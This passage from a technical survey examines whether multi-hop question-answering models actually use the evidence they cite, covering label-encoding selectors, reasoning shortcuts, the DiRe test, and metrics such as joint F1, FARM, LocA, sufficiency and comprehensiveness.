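Yu and colleagues found a more suggestive case when they trained Lei's method to judge a beer's appearance from reviews. It tended to select colour words, such as "yellow" or "dark-brown". They suspect the selector had divided the colours into one group for good reviews and another for bad ones. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the whole review, which suggests that what the method had learned about colours did not carry over well to new reviews. But colour is part of a beer's appearance, so some of these words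 may have been real evidence.

### Repairs for the selector

One proposal is to tell the selector the label. Yu and colleagues first train a classifier on the full text, then give its prediction to the selector as an extra input, so that the selector knows which verdict it has to justify. They expected this to make codes easier, and it did. Their remedy is a third network, the complement adversary, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector pays a penalty

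$$L_{\text{gap}} = \max\left(0,\; L_{\text{kept}} - L_{\text{rest}} + m\right)$$

where $L_{\text{kept}}$ is the answerer's loss, $L_{\text{rest}}$ is the adversary's loss, and $m$ is the margin by which the adversary should do worse. Suppose $m$ is 0.5. If the selector sends only the sentence about Windhoek, the adversary still has all the facts about the deserts, and both losses might be 0.1. The penalty is then 0.5. If the selector takes all the relevant facts, the adversary has to guess between yes and no, its loss rises to 0.69, and the penalty disappears.

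The table shows results on beer reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance. The models selected eight words on average, and a classifier that read everything reached 87.1%.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, with adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Told the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Told the label, with adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 |

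When the selector had access to the label, its answerer was nearly always right even though almost all of the evidence was left in the unselected words, as one would expect if the selection encoded the label. On the full reviews, human annotators had also marked 68.4% of the words this selector chose, compared with 86.1% for Lei's method. Adding the adversary raised the figure to 85.7%, but some evidence still remained outside the selection, since the unselected words were enough to predict the right label 73.6% of the time.

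It also can't rule out a code. Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector could add its signal to all the relevant evidence. In the desert example, the explanation would then contain the three facts a reader needs and a stray sentence about Windhoek. The answerer could ignore the facts and look for the extra comma. Such an explanation would look better than the code alone and be harder to detect.

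Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, try to make the channel unreliable. During training, they replace some of the selected words with random ones before the answerer reads them. Words that are common across all documents are the most likely to be replaced, so a code made of such words stops working. On MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages, the F1 between the selections and human annotations rose from 19.3 to 23.8. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, it rose from 36.7 to 39.5, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%.

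Noise helped powerful selectors most. It raised the F1 on film reviews from 27.6 to 33.3 when the selector's BERT weights could adapt to the task, but only from 30.0 to 30.5 when they were frozen. This fits the theory, since a stronger selector is better able to work out the answer itself. But this F1 measures agreement with annotators, which is a test of plausibility. Zheng's three most positive words would agree with annotators quite well, and they would mostly survive the noise because they are informative.

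Training on gold facts penalizes crude codes, since the sentence about Windhoek isn't gold and selecting it raises the cross-entropy. Storek and colleagues note that many applications have no such annotations. Even where annotations exist, they don't always solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg assume in their example that the selector learned to hide "Iran" from human annotations, because people avoid giving such a word as a reason.

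HotpotQA's annotators knew the answer when they marked the facts, so a selector has to work out much of the answer to imitate them. For example, it can't identify the Kalahari's area as the relevant fact without first connecting Ghanzi to the Kalahari. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that selection could work as a true summary if the selector had no access to the final task, but they know of no model with this property. The pipeline of Nishida and colleagues needed joint training to do better than a system that always declines, but joint training also gives a selector the chance to learn a code.

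In Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal, the model first answers from the full text. A selector then picks evidence, and the system checks that the model gives the same answer from that evidence alone. This removes the opportunity for a code, because the model answers before the evidence is selected. But the proposal also lacks coupling as Schuff and colleagues define it, since the model may have used any part of the text. The check shows only that the selected evidence would have been enough for the model to reach the same answer.

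### Correlations that selection creates

In the cases so far, the selector had to work out the answer. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a code can also arise by chance, even if the data contain no misleading patterns.

Suppose half the answers are yes and every text offers sentences with and without commas, so that commas are no guide to the answer. Early in training, the selector happens to send a comma sentence for 60% of the yes questions and 40% of the no questions. In the data, the probability of yes given a comma is 0.5. In what the answerer receives, it is 0.6:

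$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{comma}) = 0.5 \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{comma}, s) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

where $s$ stands for the selector. The answerer learns to lean towards yes when it sees a comma. This lowers the loss whenever the selector sends a comma for yes, so the imbalance grows. In one example, which Liu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, the entire explanation for a positive beer review is a full stop.

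This kind of problem can be hard to correct in training. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how an answerer overfits to whatever its selector sends. If the answerer has trained only on comma sentences, it may do worse when it first receives the facts about the Kalahari, and the loss then makes the selector less likely to send them again. The paper adds a second answerer that reads the whole text, giving some parts more weight than others, to provide the selector with a better training signal. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that this does not guarantee that the selector and answerer will never get stuck.

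To show how little a selection needs to contain, Liu and colleagues had a selector pick about 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. An answerer trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A model trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same selections, so they seem to contain little real evidence.

This probably overstates the problem. The first answerer did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised many of its training examples. The second had never trained on scraps and may have missed evidence in them. The experiment shows that an answerer can fit meaningless selections, which is enough to misdirect the selector's training, but it doesn't show how much this happens when the selector is also trained to help the answerer.

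Their solution adds an attacker, a third network that selects words to make the answerer give the wrong label. If the answerer treats commas as a sign of yes, the attacker can select commas from texts where the answer is no. The answerer then learns to give each label the same probability on whatever the attacker selects.

This could also weaken real evidence, since a bad review may contain some praise. Suppose the selector picks "lovely colour" from good reviews, where the target is 1, as often as the attacker picks it from bad reviews, where the target is 0.5. The loss is lowest when the answerer outputs the average, 0.75, so it would still predict a good review, but with less confidence. If the phrase is rarer in bad reviews, this output is higher.

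After this training, the attacker succeeded about half the time, close to chance. On beer reviews, agreement with human annotators was 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points higher than with Lei's method in all nine comparisons. The text experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be noise. All eight datasets are classification tasks, which give an attacker far fewer possible answers to try than HotpotQA does.

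### Shortcuts within the right facts

Even a perfect selector can't make the answerer use everything it receives. One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain reserve in the Congo protects. One gold paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and the other says that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. Min, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) that only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal. A model can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

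They built a model that has to work this way because it runs BERT on each paragraph separately. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for "no answer here", then it returns the answer from the paragraph where that score is lowest. Its F1 was 67.1, while the best systems that could combine paragraphs scored just below 70. When they cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word, the model's F1 was still 52.1.

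People can do the same. On 200 questions with a bridge between two articles, graduate students scored an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and others scored 82.1 without the gold paragraph that contains the bridge. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, usually because only one paragraph contained an answer of the right type. In 26, part of the question was redundant, and 8 were not two-step questions at all. (The other four had faulty annotations.)

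In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) used a model that scores each sentence without seeing the others. It found a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Finding such a sentence is easier than giving the answer, because a sentence may contain several names of the right type. In a multiple-choice version of the dataset, a model that saw only the question and ten options chose correctly 68.0% of the time. A more complex model that also read the text reached only 70.0%.

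Harder distractors help only partly. Min and colleagues replaced the usual ones with paragraphs likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Training on such distractors raised it to 60.1. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote documents designed to make models that take a shortcut answer wrongly. These documents sharply reduced a strong model's performance. Training on them made the model more robust, as did adding a component that directs its attention to different parts of the question at each step.

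### How much of a score comes from separate facts

These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but ordinary models, which can read everything together, might not use them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that works on any model. "DiRe" is short for disconnected reasoning, which means using each fact without considering the other.

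In this test, the model answers each question twice, once without the first gold paragraph and once without the second. The test keeps the answer with the higher model confidence. If that answer is right, the model can answer the question correctly without being given both paragraphs together.

Suppose a model is asked for the area of the desert around Ghanzi. Without the paragraph about the town, it still answers 900,000 square kilometres, with a confidence of 0.8, because the Kalahari is the only desert in the remaining text. Without the paragraph about the Kalahari, it gives the town's area, with a confidence of 0.3. The test keeps the answer with the higher confidence and counts the question as solvable by disconnected reasoning.

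For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the model's F1 on the original and its F1 on the test, so a model gets no credit for a question it can answer only when a paragraph is missing. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an overall F1 of 71.9. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of those points. Only the other 17.5 depended on having both paragraphs, about the same as for the much simpler HotpotQA baseline. Most of XLNet's apparent improvement over the baseline therefore came from something other than combining facts.

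Models can use the same shortcut to pick the facts. A model that was trained on the test data but never saw both gold paragraphs at once identified them with an F1 of 91.2. Even a perfect list of supporting facts is therefore weak evidence that a model connected them.

Two checks support the method. A version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time scored almost the same on the test as on the original questions, as expected, since it couldn't combine paragraphs. Giving the models a little practice with incomplete texts also made hardly any difference, so unfamiliarity with such texts doesn't explain the results. But the 17.5 points are a cautious estimate, because a model that could have answered from one paragraph may still connect the two when it has both, and the test can't detect this.

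Trivedi and colleagues also made a harder version of the dataset. Each question comes with three texts, one containing both gold paragraphs and the other two missing one each. The model must identify the sufficient text, and it gets no credit for the question if it makes a single mistake. The F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning, when trained to do so, fell from 59.8 to 40.7, which is a clear improvement but still high. *MuSiQue* (2021) addresses the problem earlier, when the questions are constructed. It composes new questions from simple ones so that the answer to one becomes part of the next, and keeps those that require connected reasoning.

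### Training on the reasoning steps

If models skip steps, training them to predict the steps might help. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained a joint model to give the answer, the supporting sentences and the links between entities, such as "Charles of Valois, father, Philip III of France". They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset similar to HotpotQA, and a sample of about 4,600 HotpotQA questions that have such links.

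They tested whether models use position as a shortcut, because many answers are in the first sentence of a paragraph. They added an unrelated sentence to each paragraph and measured how much exact match fell. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model trained only on answers lost 13.4% of its score, and one trained on all three tasks lost 8.9%. On the HotpotQA sample, training on the steps increased the loss from 3.0% to 5.1% when the added sentence was unrelated, but reduced it from 4.0% to 1.3% when the sentence was related.

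Then they changed the questions, for example by asking only for one step of the original. The model trained on all three tasks lost 53.6% of its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 48.5% for the one trained only on answers, even though training on the steps should help most here. When the three-task model predicted the links correctly, it answered correctly only 37.5% of the time. It could predict that the father of Charles of Valois was Philip III and still get the question about his father wrong. This is some of the most direct evidence for the third view, because the model didn't use a correct explanation that contained the answer. But this was a joint model, and an answerer that read only the links would have had fewer ways to go wrong.

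It is still unclear how common disconnected reasoning is in current language models. The DiRe test would be easy to run on them but harder to interpret, because Trivedi and colleagues warn that it unfairly penalizes a model that has already learned a missing fact and connects it properly. The missed warnings in the GRACE experiments show that a trained Qwen3-4B sometimes answers without the evidence, but they do not show how it combines facts when it has them.

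In modern models, written reasoning can play a role similar to the selector's. If the answer already appears in the reasoning, as it may have in Li, Shi and Li's experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the final step may do little more than copy it.

### What a reader can still check

Defenders of selection can reply that it still limits what the answerer saw. Liu and colleagues call this "certification of exclusion", meaning that text outside the selection cannot have contributed to the prediction. With fresh encoding, this holds whatever code or shortcut the model has learned, but a joint model doesn't guarantee it. A reader who gets only the sentence about Windhoek can see that it doesn't support the answer and reject it. If she gets the Kalahari's area without the sentence that places Ghanzi there, she can see that a link is missing.

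The guarantee covers only the answerer, not the whole system. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a customer who wants to know whether a product's sturdiness affected the model's verdict on a review. If the selector passed on only the word "nice", the answerer never received the text about sturdiness, but that text may be why the selector chose "nice".

Settling such a question requires understanding the selector, which seems to be hard. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in review sentences with synonyms. Even when the model's verdict stayed the same, its selection changed in 33.5% of cases for the more accurate of two models and 22.6% for the other. They then showed machine learning students ten of a model's decisions and asked which selection came from the original sentence and which from the altered one. The students got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. This instability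 makes it hard for people to predict which evidence a selector will pass on, but it isn't evidence of a code.

A selected explanation helps a reader check an individual answer more than it helps her judge whether the model relies on shortcuts. A reader who sees both gold paragraphs about the bonobo can confirm that its former name was the pygmy chimpanzee, even if the model only looked for an animal. But she wouldn't learn from them that the same model might fail when a text describes two animals.

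## What the coupling scores measure

Readers can check explanations one at a time, but a developer choosing between two systems needs a score that covers thousands of questions. Some of the scores researchers have proposed compare the output with annotators' labels, while others depend on where the answer appears or whether it changes when someone deletes part of the text. All of them can fail to detect a decoupled explanation, and most can also give a good one a low score.

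### Joint F1

The HotpotQA leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which Yang and colleagues introduced with the dataset. For each question, one multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the facts, does the same with recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two products:

$$P_J = P_A P_S \qquad R_J = R_A R_S \qquad F_J = \frac{2 P_J R_J}{P_J + R_J}$$

$A$ stands for the answer and $S$ for the supporting facts. Precision and recall for the answer depend on how many words it shares with the gold answer. Researchers still use the measure with language models. *Bactrainus* (2025) uses the official formulas to score models such as Llama 3.1, and joint F1 is the main HotpotQA score in *Compiled Memory* (2026), which refines GPT-4o's written instructions.

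In the Ghanzi output, the answer has a precision and recall of 1, and the facts have 0.5 for both. The two products are 0.5, so joint F1 is also 0.5, even though nobody could use the explanation to check the figure. The score would be the same if the explanation listed the sentence with the Kalahari's area instead of the one that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, although a reader could then at least see where the 900,000 square kilometres came from. Joint F1 depends on how many gold sentences the system lists, regardless of whether they include the one that contains the answer.

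Joint F1 is even less suited to wrong answers. Suppose the model gives the area of Ghanzi, 117,910 square kilometres, and lists only the sentence that states it. The list contains no gold facts, so joint F1 is 0, the same as for a list with a random sentence about another desert. If the model gives the same wrong figure but lists the two Kalahari sentences, joint F1 can be 0.5, because "117,910 km²" shares one of its two words with "900,000 km²". The model then scores higher for leaving out the sentence its wrong answer came from than for listing it.

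Joint F1 is useful for noticing when a system improves its answers at the expense of its facts. This happened in *Compiled Memory*, where the first version of the method drew lessons only about how to reach the answer. Answer F1 rose and fact F1 fell. The paper describes this as the answer becoming decoupled from the attribution, but a lower fact F1 shows only that the listed sentences agreed less well with the annotators' choice. (The paper also describes joint F1 as the product of the two F1 scores, which is not quite the official formula. If the answer and the facts both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, the product is 0.44 and the official score is 0.40.)

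### The fact-removal score

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that compare a model with itself and need no gold labels, so they apply equally to right and wrong answers. One of them, FARM, is based on removing facts.

1. The model answers every question with the full text and selects its facts.
2. The tester deletes up to $k$ of the selected facts from the text, starting with the one the model rated most relevant, and runs the model again. If it selected $k$ facts or fewer, the tester deletes them all.
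3. The tester goes back to the full text, deletes up to $k$ of the unselected sentences in the same order, and runs the model again.

The share of questions whose answer changed in step 2 is $c_{\text{rel}}(k)$, where "rel" is short for relevant. The share whose answer changed in step 3 is $c_{\text{irr}}(k)$, for irrelevant. The score combines the two:

$$\text{FARM}(k) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)}$$

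FARM is 1 if deleting selected facts always changes the answer and deleting other sentences never does. Schuff and colleagues set $k$ to 4, which they say is the largest number of gold facts for any question, although Nishida and colleagues counted up to eight. For the 2019 joint model of Qi and colleagues, deleting selected facts changed 77.06% of the answers and deleting unselected ones changed 16.39%, so FARM is 0.7706 / (1 + 0.1639) = 0.662.

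FARM is hard to interpret because it can be above zero when coupling is absent. If both kinds of deletion change the answer equally often, at a rate $c$, the explanation has no special influence on the answer, but FARM is $c/(1 + c)$. A model whose answer changes whatever the tester deletes therefore gets 0.5. The original HotpotQA baseline also gets 0.50 (0.6250 / 1.2481), although deleting its selected facts changed its answers two and a half times as often as deleting other sentences. Subtracting the rate for other sentences from the rate for selected facts would distinguish the two models, giving 0 for the one whose answer always changes and 0.38 for the original baseline. The 2019 model would get 0.61.

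The two deletions are also unequal in size. Systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard typically list two or three sentences, so step 2 usually removes the whole explanation. The ten paragraphs contain about 41 sentences on average, so step 3 removes only about a tenth of the rest. In the Ghanzi example, the unlisted sentence with the Kalahari's area had a probability of 0.1. If the model gave four other unlisted sentences higher probabilities, step 3 would leave the silent fact in the text. FARM may still detect it in step 2, because the model can still answer 900,000 square kilometres without its explanation.

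### What a changed answer shows

A joint model copies its answer from the text. If the tester deletes the sentence containing that answer, the model has to answer differently unless the same words appear elsewhere. In the 2019 model, 67.48% of the answers were in the selected facts, so deleting the answer text could by itself account for most of the 77.06% of answers that changed. A high $c_{\text{rel}}$ is therefore good evidence that the answer was in the explanation, but weaker evidence that the model used the other facts there.

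The model may well not use those other facts. Suppose it lists both Kalahari sentences but finds the answer by looking for the only desert in the text. Step 2 deletes both sentences together, so the answer changes and FARM gives full credit. Deleting the listed facts one at a time would show that the sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari made no difference. FARM(1) doesn't do this, since it deletes only the top-rated fact.

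Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. If another paragraph also states the Kalahari's area, the model can still find the answer after its explanation is removed. FARM then falls even if the model had relied entirely on the sentences it listed. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal case assumes no redundancy. A language model's memory of the area lowers FARM in the same way.

A model can also raise its score by selecting too many sentences. If it selects all 41, its explanation is the entire text, step 3 has nothing to delete, and $c_{\text{irr}}$ is 0. Step 2 still deletes the four sentences the model rated highest, which probably include the gold facts. With the 2019 model's relevance ratings, $c_{\text{rel}}$ would stay at roughly 0.77 or rise, and FARM would rise from 0.66 to at least about 0.77.

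Finally, any difference between the two answers counts as a change. In their user study, Schuff and colleagues treated "Firth of Clyde" and "Firth of Clyde, Scotland" as the same answer, but under the formula, taken literally, they are different. This matters more for a language model that composes its answers, because the wording can vary from run to run. That variation would raise both rates, so the tester would need some way to recognise equivalent answers.

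### The answer-location score

The second score of Schuff and colleagues, LocA, needs no deletions:

$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I/A}{1 + O/A} = \frac{I}{A + O}$$

$I$ is the number of answers inside the selected facts, $O$ is the number outside them, and $A$ is the total number of answers. For the 2019 model, 67.48% of answers were inside and 11.55% were outside, so LocA is 0.6748 / (1 + 0.1155) = 0.605.

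The two percentages add up to 79.03%, so about a fifth of the answers are not counted as either inside or outside a fact. These are answers from article titles and, presumably, yes-or-no answers, which Yang and colleagues found for 6 of 100 sampled questions. They lower LocA but are not evidence of poor coupling. Even if the 2019 model had placed all the remaining answers inside its facts, it would have scored only 0.79. Of the answers counted as inside or outside, 85% were inside.

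LocA reliably detects an unlisted fact that contains the answer, as in the Ghanzi output. It does not detect when an unlisted sentence led the model to an answer in a listed one. It also gives full credit to shortcuts, because an answer can lie inside a listed fact even if the model didn't draw it from that fact for the reasons a reader would assume.

Unused facts don't affect LocA at all, so the score is very easy to inflate. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff and colleagues built an artificial system that gives the gold answers and lists every sentence as a fact, with explanations averaging 924 words. It scored 0.998 on LocA, the same as a system that lists exactly the gold facts. The two systems' joint F1 scores did differ, at 0.118 for the system that lists everything and practically 1 for the other. A developer who chooses systems by LocA should therefore at least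 track explanation length too.

### Answers without a position

The original LocA requires the position of each answer, which is available when a model copies a span but not when it writes the answer word by word. For *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff and colleagues had only the leaderboard systems' outputs, so they checked whether the answer's words appear anywhere in the listed facts. This string-matching version works for any system, including current language models.

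Answers can also match the facts by chance. A system with random answers and random facts scored 0.107. If every answer counted as either inside or outside the facts, about 19% of the answers matched, although the random facts make up only about 6% of the sentences. Some of the random answers were probably common words.

Formatting may also make a coupling score too low. The system S2G-large scored only 0.119, despite an answer F1 of 0.80 and a fact F1 of 0.88, and two other versions of S2G had similar results. Nearly all gold answers appear in the gold facts, so when a system does well on both, most of its answers should appear in its explanation. Schuff and colleagues do not explain the low score, but differences in how S2G writes its answers, such as capitals or spacing, seem a more likely cause than a complete lack of coupling.

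*Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction* (Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler percentage for a model that generates its answers. The model, PathFiD, extends FiD, which writes only the answer. PathFiD writes one sequence: the title of the first article and markers for its supporting sentences, the same for the second article, and then the answer. Another version, PathFiD+, reads the paragraphs in pairs so that it can connect them earlier.

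| Where the model's answer appears (%) | FiD | PathFiD | PathFiD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the gold facts | 90.8 | 92.1 | 95.6 |
| In the model's own facts | none given | 90.3 | 94.3 |

LocA's formula would give 0.82 for 90.3% of answers inside the facts and 9.7% outside, so LocA scores and these percentages are not directly comparable. Both PathFiD models' answers appear slightly more often in the annotators' facts than in the facts the models list. FiD lists no facts, yet 90.8% of its answers appear in the annotators' facts. A model can evidently reach a high percentage just by answering well and separately listing the sentences an annotator would choose.

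PathFiD writes the facts before the answer, so its answer can depend on them. It doesn't have to, because the model can also read all ten paragraphs while writing. Yavuz and colleagues call the overlap strong evidence, but "quite implicit" as an account of how the model reached its answer. They also point out that a model that copies spans could get a perfect percentage by looking for its answer in its predicted facts.

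### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Neither FARM nor LocA tests what happens when the model has only its explanation to read. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, use a pair of scores that includes this test. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the explanation:

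$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the explanation is missing, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when everything else is missing, and despite its name should be low. (Some later papers reverse the sign.)

A joint model might give the answer 900,000 square kilometres a probability of 0.9. If it reads only the two sentences that the HotpotQA baseline listed for the Ghanzi question, the probability is 0, since neither contains the figure. Sufficiency is then 0.9, the worst possible value here, which reveals that the model used a fact it didn't list. If the model reads only the two Kalahari sentences and gives the answer a probability of 0.88, sufficiency is 0.02. Adding the useless sentence about Ghanzi's size would probably change little, so this score doesn't detect unused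 facts either.

An explanation that contains the entire text gets a perfect sufficiency of 0. DeYoung and colleagues limit this problem by fixing the explanation's length. For methods that give each word an importance score, they average the results from using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They also report results for randomly chosen words as a baseline.

On MultiRC, the question-answering dataset, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.036, barely above the 0.029 for random words, although they agreed best with the human annotations. LIME, which estimates importance by running the model on altered versions of the input, reached 0.213. It has an advantage because it chooses words by a test similar to the one used to compute the score.

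DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate these scores for models in which one part selects text and another answers from it. They consider such models inherently faithful if the two parts encode the text separately. As a result, the benchmark doesn't test the models in which the selected text is most likely to serve as a code for the answer.

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found several ways the scores can mislead. One of their datasets contains Wikipedia comments that a model must classify as personal attacks or not. In one comment with two insults, the annotators had marked only one. Deleting the marked insult lowered the model's confidence by just 0.001, because the other was enough to classify the comment as an attack. In a harmless comment, an empty explanation scored as almost perfectly sufficient, because the model classifies text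 as harmless unless it contains an insult.

Their remedy is to compare each score with what the model does when it reads nothing. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with the full text, 0.75 with the explanation and 0.6 with no text. The full text adds 0.3 and the explanation adds 0.15, so the explanation supplies only half of what the text contributes, even though the loss of 0.15 from the full-text score looks small. This correction would be particularly useful for language models that remember many of the answers. It becomes unstable when the model is nearly as sure without the text as with it, because the tester then divides by a number close to zero.

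Carton and colleagues also found that the scores depend heavily on the model. In five of six datasets, the same human explanations were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for at least one much simpler and less accurate classifier. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness could also keep changing during training after accuracy had stabilized. Small differences between two models' scores may therefore have little to do with their explanations.

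One proposed test for unused evidence is to delete random parts of the explanation and plot how quickly the scores get worse. If deleting half of an explanation doesn't reduce its sufficiency, the explanation must contain irrelevant or redundant material. A tester could also run this test on HotpotQA by deleting whole sentences, although most explanations there are too short to give much of a curve.

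### Reactions to damaged text

All the scores based on deletion assume that a model's output changes because evidence was removed, but it may change because the remaining text reads strangely. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this can distort the results.

They did not change the original classifier or its explanations, but trained a second model to detect whether an input was a normal text, an explanation on its own, or a text with its explanation removed. The combined system returned the classifier's usual output for normal texts, complete confidence in the original label for explanations on their own, and zero confidence in that label for texts with the explanation removed.

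On film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any of the real methods had scored without the trick. The answers and explanations that a user would see did not change, and the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4.

The same trick could probably raise FARM. A network would only have to detect that the most relevant sentences are missing and return a different answer. Developers are unlikely to build this on purpose, but a model could learn something similar by accident if training rewards it for changing its answer when its evidence is damaged, as in the method of Akter and colleagues.

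It is less clear how much unfamiliar text distorts the scores of models not trained in this way. Every HotpotQA question in training comes with its gold facts, so a text without them is unfamiliar. Yet when Trivedi and colleagues trained models on some incomplete texts, the results hardly changed. Training on texts with random deletions is a sensible precaution, but it slightly changes the model being tested.

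### Answers that the selector encodes

A selector that encodes the answer affects different scores differently. In the earlier two-deserts example, the irrelevant sentence with a comma is perfectly sufficient because the answerer treats the comma as a yes.

FARM can expose the code if the tester reruns the whole system. After the deletion, the selector can still infer the answer from the facts about the two deserts, and it sends another sentence with a comma. The answer stays the same, which lowers both $c_{\text{rel}}$ and comprehensiveness. But if the tester reruns only the answerer, the missing comma may change the answer, which would make the code look like a good explanation. If the selector sends the comma along with all the relevant facts, the deletion removes both. The selector can then no longer infer the answer, so even rerunning the whole system won't show that the answerer used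 only the comma.

A separate score, EVAL-X, was meant to solve this. It uses a model to predict the label from the explanation. This model is trained separately from the selector, on texts with random words missing, so it shouldn't be able to decode a private code. However, Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the label that get the best possible EVAL-X scores.

The table assumes that the tester reruns the whole system after each deletion.

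| Measure | Silent facts | Unused facts | Answer encoded by the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint F1 | Only if the missing fact is gold | Only if the extra fact is not gold | Only if the code uses non-gold sentences or omits gold ones |
| FARM(4) | Often, but can miss low-rated facts | Only if the whole explanation is unused | A code alone, but not one added to the real evidence |
| LocA | Only if the fact contains the answer | No | No |
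| String-matching LocA and PathFiD's percentage | As for LocA, with some false matches | No | No |
| Sufficiency | Yes, unless the model can answer without the fact | No | No |
| Comprehensiveness | Only if the remaining text still supports the answer | Only if the whole explanation is unused | A code alone, but not one added to the real evidence |

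## What coupling gains and what it costs in accuracy

Schuff and colleagues compared four systems on the HotpotQA development set: Qi and colleagues' joint model and the Select and Forget system, each with and without the regulariser. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Joint model | Select and Forget | Joint model, regularised | Select and Forget, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 60.6 |
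| Fact precision | 78.0 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 70.1 |
| Fact recall | 85.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Joint F1 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| FARM(4) | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 76.6 |
| LocA | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 75.6 |
| Answers outside the selected facts | 11.6 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Answers changed by deleting unselected facts | 16.4 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Each remedy raised both coupling scores, and the two together raised them most. The regulariser left the joint model's answer F1 about the same, a difference of 0.2 points, while Select and Forget lost 3.8 points. Each system has only one result, so we can't tell how much a second training run would differ. But with 7,405 questions the sampling error is only about half a point, so the 3.8-point loss is probably real, while the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance.

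The plain joint model has the highest joint F1, the score the leaderboard uses, and the combined system has the lowest. A developer who chose by joint F1 would pick the system with the weakest coupling.

### How much of the gain comes from longer explanations

The regulariser makes the joint model list more sentences, as expected from its formula. HotpotQA has about 2.4 gold facts per question, so the average precision and recall imply that the plain joint model lists roughly 2.6 sentences per question and the regularised one roughly 3.4. About three quarters of the added sentences are not gold facts.

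A longer list of explanation facts will contain more of the answers even if the model answers as before. The regulariser cut the share of gold facts missing from the explanation by more than half, from 14.7% to 6.7%. Answers outside the explanation fell by less, about 40%. Nearly all gold answers lie in gold facts, so the longer lists could account for all of the improvement in LocA. Longer lists also tend to raise FARM.

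One could easily check this by lowering the plain joint model's threshold for listing a fact until its recall also reaches 93%, then computing both scores again. If they matched those of the regularised model, a lower threshold would achieve as much as the extra loss term. Schuff and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Select and Forget doesn't have this problem. Its precision and recall are almost the same as the joint model's, so its explanations are about equally long, yet the share of answers outside them fell from 11.6% to 1.5%. This is the best evidence in the table that a remedy changed where the answers come from.

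Not all of those answers moved into the explanation. The share inside rose only from 67.5% to 71.7%, while the share that LocA counts as neither inside nor outside rose from 21.0% to 26.8%. Some of these answers come from article titles, and Schuff and colleagues do not say whether the mask covers titles. If it doesn't, the model can take an answer from an article's title without selecting any of the article's sentences, and LocA won't count that answer as outside the explanation.

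Select and Forget still changes 13.9% of its answers when unselected facts are removed from the text. Information from those facts may be getting past the mask, or removing them may change which facts the model selects. We can't tell which from the rate alone, because the regularised joint model has no mask and changes only 11.4% of its answers. Both regularised systems have high recall, which leaves fewer useful sentences to remove.

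### Where the lost answers come from

Select and Forget loses more accuracy than the joint model when the selection contains no gold facts, but such total misses occur on only about 2% of questions for either system. If Select and Forget had handled its total misses as well as the joint model did, its exact match would have risen by only 0.1 points, a small part of the 3.4-point gap between the two systems.

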